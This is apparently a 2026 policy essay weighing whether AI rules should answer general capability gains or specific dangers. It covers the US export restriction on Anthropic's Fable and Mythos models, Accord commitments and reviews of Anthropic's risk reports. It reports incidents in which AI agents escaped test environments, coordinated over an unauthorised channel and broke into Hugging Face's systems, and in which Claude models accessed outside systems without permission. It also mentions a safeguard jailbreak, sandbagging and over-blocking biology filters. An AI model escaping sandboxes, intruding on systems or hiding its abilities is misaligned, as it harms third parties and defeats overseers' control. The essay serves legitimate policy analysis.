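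The benchmark is classified, so the public cannot know how well a model has to hack to qualify. On 9 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, published a coalition letter urging the president to release the voluntary framework and criticising the confidential process.

### How the government cut off Fable and Mythos

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

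On the night of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a way around the safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning. A source at Anthropic said the government phoned at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat". Anthropic did not comply and received a formal letter at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

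Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The restriction covered citizens of allied countries, foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Americans lost access too, because Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

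### What prompted the restriction

The letter gave no specific reason, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the decision to Amazon's report. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

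The official account differs. Jeffrey Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office. He told a House committee in July that the government had acted on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He also said that BIS had not held a formal review with other departments, because this kind of letter does not require one.

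Both accounts could be true, since Amazon's report may have led the government to evaluate the models again. But officials had less than a day between Amazon's call and the letter, so any evaluation of the new method was quick. They did have earlier evidence, because the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release.

Anthropic says the report revealed nothing dangerous that was unique to its models. In its tests, less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried could also write the exploit, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but Katie Moussouris, an outside expert who runs Luta Security and read the report, broadly agreed. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask. A source familiar with the government's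 thinking blamed Anthropic for dismissing the problem instead of fixing it or pausing access.

If Anthropic is right about the weaker models, what Fable did for Amazon cannot explain why the government restricted only Anthropic's models. An administration official gave a better explanation, telling Axios that other companies' models had not reached Mythos's level and that any model that did would have to go through the administration. The government was apparently responding to exceptional hacking ability combined with a sign that the safeguards might fail.

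### Whether a chatbot's answer is an export

The restriction also rested on an unusual reading of export law. BIS used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence. US law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But the rule applies only if someone "releases" the technology, and a person who chats with Fable never sees the model's code or weights (the numbers it learned in training).

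Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it a stretch to call this a release. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as a release. The government could reply that foreign companies can copy many of a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. The essay compares distillation to working out a program's source code from the version a computer runs. That is also possible with enough effort, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover that version.

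The letter cited a regulation on military intelligence that applies to particular countries, including China and Russia, although the restriction covered foreigners from all countries. It also cited a law that permits temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security, which looks like a closer fit. On 18 June, in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) called the restriction a significant new use of export powers that raised questions for AI companies in general. On 23 June, at least one lawsuit challenged the restriction.

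### How the government eased the restriction

The government lifted the restriction in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Fable stayed restricted and that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable returned the next day.

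Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier that blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If they thought that of the old safeguards too, it is harder to see why the restriction was necessary.

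Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to share information about serious jailbreaks, which are methods of getting around safeguards. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began to draft a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The proposed scale has four criteria:

1. How much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do.
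2. How many kinds of attack it makes possible.
3. How little effort an attacker needs to use it.
4. How easily people can find out about it.

If Anthropic's evidence is right, the Amazon method would score very low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same things without a jailbreak. A shared scale could make the next dispute more predictable, though the companies that wrote it would benefit from low scores.

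The episode also put pressure on developers to follow the executive order's "voluntary" process. S&P Global quotes Kessler saying that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow it. A developer can still decline to show the government a new model, but it now risks losing its foreign customers without warning.

### Warnings from the security agencies

While the restriction was still in force, the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies (those of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning dated 22 June. They wrote in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) that frontier models would probably exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence within months. CyberScoop reports that the agencies expected advanced hacking abilities to become broadly available within the year, even if AI companies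 tried to restrict them. The agencies cited no secret intelligence for this forecast.

The agencies gave their advice to organisations that might be attacked, rather than to AI developers. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* lists five steps:

- Disconnect systems that do not need to be online.
- Install security updates faster.
- Deal with old systems that no longer receive updates.
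- Limit who can reach important systems.
- Rehearse the response to a successful attack.

None of these depends on a particular model, so they remain useful if the agencies are wrong about the timing.

Britain's NCSC returned to the subject on 1 December, the day AISI reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated network. In NCSC's post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, Peter Haigh argues that the progress of frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. Like the Five Eyes statement, the post creates no legal duty. In both, governments responded to a specific gain in AI capability by asking defenders to prepare. Governments can do this even when the models come from abroad or anyone can download them.

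### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI, applies to companies that train and release frontier models, whatever a particular model can do. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed it with Trump on 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control:

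1. The company monitors each model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Specific dangers still shaped the text. The companies agreed to ensure that their models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways, and three of them had recently disclosed such incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from inside a test and accessed other organisations' systems without permission.

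The Accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House announced several after a meeting on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a first board committee meeting on whether it is complying with the Accord.

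The commitments remain voluntary, and no date has been set for the auditors to finish their work. For now, a company could meet every deadline by hiring an auditor, even if no audit has been done. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

### Has mathematics or office work prompted any rules?

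The closest thing to a government response to AI progress in mathematics is the advice the NSA issued on 2 December, after the AI companies' discoveries about encryption now in use. The NSA urged the owners of national security systems, such as military command networks, to move faster to post-quantum encryption. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, the agency asked them to list everywhere they use cryptography, plan to replace hardware they cannot update, and make sure new systems can switch algorithms.

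The NSA called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat", but its joint statement with two other agencies that day ruled out an immediate and widespread threat. In ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*, security executive Steve Povolny offers a sensible explanation for the difference: the joint statement is about attacks now, while the NSA is also concerned about messages that enemies store now to decrypt later.

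Even this advice is only partly a response to AI. The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* notes that new equipment for national security systems already had to use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. An earlier executive order had also moved the federal deadline for completing the switch from 2035 to 2030. A June order on cryptographic attacks addressed the danger from future quantum computers, according to a summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026). The AI discoveries made this existing programme more urgent because they weakened encryption. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though far more famous, prompted no comparable measure.

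OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians is a company response to AI progress in mathematics, but it deals with credit and publication rather than danger. The NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend cryptography research, which would come closer to a restriction on mathematics, though the request concerned codebreaking.

Office automation has prompted even less of a response. Some laws cover AI in the office, but only for particular uses. The EU AI Act has special rules for systems that screen job applicants, and Colorado has a law against algorithmic discrimination, which xAI has challenged in court with the Justice Department's support. Such rules can apply to a crude scoring program but not to a highly capable bookkeeping agent. An agent that closed a company's accounts perfectly would not cross the thresholds for hacking, biology or AI research unless the same model had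 also become dangerous in one of those fields.

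## Should policy respond to general gains or to specific dangers?

A general gain in capability is a good reason to retest AI models and prepare defences, while a specific danger is a better reason to restrict them. Several proposals from 2026 make roughly this distinction, but they disagree about who should measure the gains and whether a government should be able to stop a company.

### Models that are safe because they are limited

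Some of the best evidence for general triggers comes from METR's reviews of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had concluded that its models, as of July, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but they thought this was mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

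If the case for a model's safety is that it is not capable enough to do great harm, every general gain weakens that case, even when no test has found a new danger. The company then has to make the case again for each stronger model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that the relevant abilities might change suddenly as models get bigger.

A supporter of specific triggers could accept all this and still want a narrower rule. Anthropic's argument rests partly on the claim that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. A company could test for that ability and ignore gains in mathematics. But a model good at hiding what it does might also hide that ability during the test. In 2025 OpenAI said it was still developing tests for deliberate underperformance, or "sandbagging".

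The METR review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

### Late tests and unexpected harm

Specific triggers depend on tests, which often lag behind the models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, examined whether Anthropic's models as of 15 July could dangerously speed up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted by Mowshowitz, went further and said it looked as if Anthropic had crossed its threshold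 for "dramatic acceleration". The review came out 16 weeks after the date it covered, and by then Anthropic had finished training three newer models.

The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research had also saturated, so they could no longer measure how much better a new model was. It adds that Anthropic had disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. A specific trigger can therefore work as intended and still leave people unprotected if the safeguard it activates fails.

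Anthropic agrees that companies should build better tests and run them sooner, but says good tests are hard to build. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports the company's warning that results can depend on details such as whether questions are multiple-choice. After incidents involving its own models, Anthropic also temporarily stopped running many tests that gave models internet access. Many agents work with internet access, so safer tests without it may reveal less about the danger.

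Harm can also occur before a company finishes testing. In July, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skill with reduced safeguards when agents escaped the isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports METR's finding that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 took part in the break-in. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, admits that the company underestimated its models' real-world cyber abilities.

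Hacking was already one of the dangers OpenAI tracked, but the company misjudged how capable its models were. A rule that applied only at a model's release would have come too late.

Preparation can also take longer than building the next model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November, while Britain's timetable for replacing vulnerable encryption runs to 2035. If defenders start only after a model fails a danger test, several stronger models may come out before they finish.

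Holding a model back can make up for a late warning. In a reply to a critic, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei says Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, partly so that its partners could secure their systems. Responding to a specific danger in this way gave defenders about four months. It was possible because Anthropic controlled the models and no competitor released an equally dangerous one during that time. Open-weight models are only four to six months behind the frontier, so one company cannot give defenders much more time than that by holding back a model.

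### Dangers with a known route

A specific trigger starts with a description of how harm could happen. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks an ability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", and if the harm would be instantaneous or impossible to remedy. A practical attack on the encryption that banks use would meet these criteria, but a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not, because nobody has described a plausible way for it to cause severe harm.

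Requiring a risk to be measurable can exclude real dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for. OpenAI responded with a second list of "research categories", including nuclear weapons and models that copy themselves without permission. The list encourages researchers to develop tests, but someone still has to think of a danger before it can be listed.

Knowing how a model could cause harm also helps people choose a defence. They cannot decide from a general score whether to patch browsers or protect laboratories, and the score may be a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5 were comparable on many tests, but Mythos 5 produced about three times as many working exploits.

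Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, takes general progress more seriously as a warning. TechRadar's *Microsoft's AI boss warns we're 'crossing a threshold'* reports that he responded to the Riemann proof by calling safety and alignment "the only thing that matters". The article also notes that mathematics is a weak source of safety lessons because a computer can check a proof, but nothing comparable can guarantee that an agent will respect every restriction. So although the proof is good evidence of a model's capabilities, it is very weak evidence of how the model will behave.

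Broad limits also burden harmless work. A cap on general capability would delay improvements in theorem-proving and bookkeeping as well as in hacking. Specific safeguards burden harmless work too, but they usually affect fewer people. Amodei concedes that Anthropic's biology filters block so many harmless requests that biologists joke about them, and competitors use the problem to win customers. But a specific worry can also lead to a broad restriction. In June, the US government's concern about hacking led to everyone who used Fable being cut off, including people who used it for their accounts.

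Targeted defence has produced practical results in computer security. IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race* reports that version 150 of the Firefox browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities found during an evaluation of Mythos Preview. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes a European review of 27 software projects, in which maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 potential flaws they assessed. In Poland, the national cyber response team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in router software. The manufacturer released fixes, and the team confirmed that the fixes stopped the attacks it had observed.

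Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, argues that hackers can do real harm without the most advanced models (Help Net Security, *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says*, 2026). If she is right, limits on frontier models would leave much of today's danger in place. Patching a flaw protects against everyone who would have exploited it, whichever model they have. OpenAI stands to gain from this argument because it sells defensive tools, but the argument is sound for flaws that people actually fix.

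Many flaws remain unpatched, however. The Decoder's *OpenAI says new GPT-5.5-Cyber outperforms Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both consider the bottleneck to be patching flaws rather than finding them. OpenAI's security tool had automatically marked more than 500,000 findings as fixed, while human reviewers had confirmed another 70,000, or about 12% of the total. In *Daybreak for frontline defenders*, OpenAI promises $1 billion in subsidised access for defenders with few resources, which will help most where staff have time to install the fixes. Patching also has no close equivalent in biology, because the human body can't be updated overnight, or in AI research, where the danger is the speed of progress.

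### Comparing the triggers with invented numbers

Suppose companies plan to release 100 frontier models over several years, and 20 of them would be dangerous without extra safeguards. A general trigger restricts every model whose overall score exceeds a set threshold. A specific trigger restricts every model that fails a danger test. Four of the dangerous models pose a threat that nobody has foreseen, so no test exists for it. The tests detect 14 of the other 16.

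| | General trigger | Specific trigger |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms (out of 80 harmless models) | 32 | 4 |
| Missed dangers (out of 20 dangerous models) | 2 | 6 |
| Warning before release | 6 months | 1 month |

A policy triggered by general gains gives more warning than one triggered by specific dangers, because a developer can estimate a model's overall score early in training, while many tests for dangerous capabilities need a nearly finished model.

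Which trigger is better depends on how bad a missed danger is compared with a false alarm. If a false alarm costs 1 unit and a missed danger costs *L* units, the total costs are

general trigger: 32 + 2*L*

specific trigger: 4 + 6*L*

The two are equal when *L* is 7. Someone who thinks a missed danger is 100 times as bad as a false alarm should choose the general trigger, while someone who thinks it is only three times as bad should choose the specific one. The break-even point moves a long way when a single assumption changes:

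| Assumption changed | General trigger is better if *L* is above |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| Only 5 of the 100 models are dangerous | 33 |
| Tests exist for every danger and catch the same share as before | 56 |
| Defenders need 4 months, and releases cannot wait | 1.6 |
| General scores rise until every model passes the line | 13 |

Unforeseen dangers make the largest difference. Once tests exist for every danger, the specific trigger misses an average of only 2.5 dangerous models, so the general trigger offers very little benefit for its 28 extra false alarms. But if defenders need four months and releases cannot wait, the specific trigger's one-month warning is too short to help, and it effectively misses all 20 dangers. If releases can wait, each of the 18 models the specific trigger flags must wait three more months, or 54 months in total.

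The last row shows a serious problem for any fixed general limit. AI models keep improving, so a limit that covers only a few models today will eventually cover all of them. Regulators would have to keep raising it, and they would need evidence about specific dangers to decide how far.

### Designs that use both triggers

A combined rule starts testing and preparation in response to general gains, but restricts a model only after evidence of a specific danger. In the invented example, it would restrict at most 4 harmless models instead of 32, and would give defenders six months' notice of a stronger model instead of one month's. But it would still fail to restrict at least 6 dangerous models, because detecting general gains does not create a test for an unforeseen danger. If companies tested only the models above the general threshold, the rule could miss as many as 8 dangerous models.

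OpenAI proposed part of such a system in June in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The plan would build a national framework on existing state laws, strengthen the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and prepare the country for the risks of more powerful models. According to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models but could only recommend safeguards. The plan does not make clear what would happen if CAISI considered a model too dangerous to release.

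Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, thought the plan was reasonable. He argued that mostly unclassified tests by a civilian agency were less likely to turn into a licensing system than the classified process in President Trump's executive order. The restriction on Fable ten days after that order supports his worry about compulsory control, although the restriction was imposed under export law rather than through the classified testing.

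On 30 November Amodei proposed a law under which public agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and could block their training or release, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. A general gain in capability would therefore trigger a restriction on a single dangerous use. Mathematicians and accountants could presumably keep using the model while the company examined it.

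The waiting period may be too short. METR's investigation of acceleration at Anthropic took 78 days, which would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. METR also needed another week to publish anything, and its reviewers had unusually good access.

Amodei's critics doubt that Anthropic would accept strong enforcement. Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies, objected that a draft bill the company shared with Congress seemed to set an enormously high bar for the government to block a model. Amodei replied that he had publicly supported a power to block releases since June. Both can be right if the government has the power but needs very strong evidence to use it. In practice, such a rule might work much like OpenAI's plan, because officials could rarely meet the standard before a release.

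Regularly scheduled reviews could replace the general trigger. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that regular assessments of a whole company are more promising for misalignment risks than assessments of one model at its public release. Anthropic's current policy requires a risk report every three to six months, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Scheduled reviews can begin without agreement on a general score, and they can cover models that the company uses only internally. But a model could appear just after one report and go unexamined for months, so a large jump in ability should also prompt a review.

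Any combined system needs thresholds for restrictions, and the first ones will probably be crude. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argues that waiting for mature science could take decades, while premature rules could be badly designed and obstruct progress. He recommends that companies make rough "if-then" commitments to take specified steps if a model shows a particular ability, and improve these commitments with experience.

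The weakness of this approach is that a company can revise a threshold for its own convenience. In its August report, Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Such changes may improve a badly written rule, but outsiders need to see the old and new versions and know whether any model was close to the threshold.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned, thinks the problem lies deeper than specific rules or new laws. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he calls for attention to the companies' culture. Mowshowitz adds that people determined to get around a rule will always find a way. His objection applies equally to both triggers, since a company can choose a flattering general test as easily as a weak hacking test. This is a good reason to have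 independent testers with access to internal models, but not to leave the rules vague.

### Have OpenAI's pacing proposals appeared?

In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* divided the company's policy programme into three parts: institutions for testing and accountability, help for cyber defenders, and "pacing the frontier", which means keeping AI development from outrunning safety work. The document gives detailed proposals for helping defenders, such as having governments require AI developers, hosting companies and users to secure the systems they control. OpenAI says it will publish concrete policy proposals on pacing "soon".

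It makes sense to separate defence from decisions about the pace of AI development. A water company can fix its software without waiting for governments and AI companies to agree on how to measure general intelligence. But a specific danger can also justify slower development. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that Astra might reach the company's Critical level in hacking. OpenAI said new safeguards were guiding the pace of its development.

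The promised pacing proposals have appeared only in part. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that he gave neither a first limit nor a starting date. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Brockman set out two principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The first is that limits on how far AI surpasses people should rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is that developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold.

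These are principles rather than the concrete policies OpenAI promised. In October the company said pacing would combine agreements between developers with government action on incentives, monitoring and international cooperation. Diario TI notes that the November essay gives governments no specific role. The essay also does not explain who would check that companies respected the limits, or what would happen to a company that broke them.

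OpenAI's preferred general measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, and

perplexity = e^loss

A lower loss means better prediction. Exame reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, which correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.5 if OpenAI used natural logarithms. Pachocki expects that new abilities may appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, or a perplexity of about 2, but he does not know what they will be. At a perplexity of 2, the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

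Uncertainty about which new abilities may appear is a strong argument for a policy trigger based on general gains, since nobody can write a test for an ability they cannot name. The main weakness of such a trigger is that defenders would know something new may appear but not what to prepare for.

Perplexity also has technical problems. OpenAI measured it on a fixed sample of its own code, so outsiders cannot check the figures or compare them directly with another company's. A neutral organisation could solve this by testing every model on the same secret text. Training that comes after a model has learned to predict text would be harder to account for, because it can make the model much better at mathematics or hacking without changing the perplexity measured earlier. OpenAI therefore wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations.

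The most promising part of OpenAI's plan is its condition for passing the first threshold, which would focus on whether people can still monitor a model's behaviour. This condition tests a safeguard instead of a danger, so it could help with harms that nobody has foreseen. Good monitoring might reveal an agent breaking out of a test even if nobody had predicted how. Monitoring would offer much less protection if somebody stole the model and ran it elsewhere.

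The newsletter Stratechery describes Amodei's call to pace the frontier as unrealistic and mostly geared to political control of AI. Competition makes voluntary restraint difficult, but companies have shown some. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. These short pauses do not show that companies would accept a limit lasting years. Trump has opposed broad restrictions, but the Democrats' midterm victories may make Congress more willing to consider them.

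### Job losses need a different trigger

Office automation could justify government action even if no model ever became dangerous. Job losses probably wouldn't meet OpenAI's criteria for tracked risks, because they usually build up over time and governments can soften them with income support and retraining. Such losses are a reason for economic policy, and a threshold for hacking ability would be a poor way to decide when to start it.

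Agents can reduce employment well before they can work alone. Suppose ten clerks do a company's bookkeeping, and an agent begins to draft all of it. If checking and correcting a draft takes 70% as long as doing the work from scratch, seven clerks can do the same amount, even though the agent might score near zero on a test that counts only perfect, finished tasks. But the company would still need all ten clerks if lower costs brought in about 43% more work. Rick Chorney, the business owner whose sales quadrupled after he added AI agents, hired more people.

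Governments would learn more from data on hiring, pay and unemployment claims in each occupation than from a model's general score. They could set rules in advance, such as longer unemployment benefits when claims among office workers rise sharply. Reliability tests on real office tasks could give earlier warning. If agents got most accounting tasks right eight times out of eight, companies might stop checking much of the work, and jobs could disappear faster than past employment figures suggest.

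A cap on frontier models might delay some job losses, but it would not stop companies from finding new uses for the models they already have. It would also withhold improvements from people whose jobs were never at risk. Income support and retraining would help displaced workers whichever model replaced them, and neither requires deciding whether that model is dangerous.
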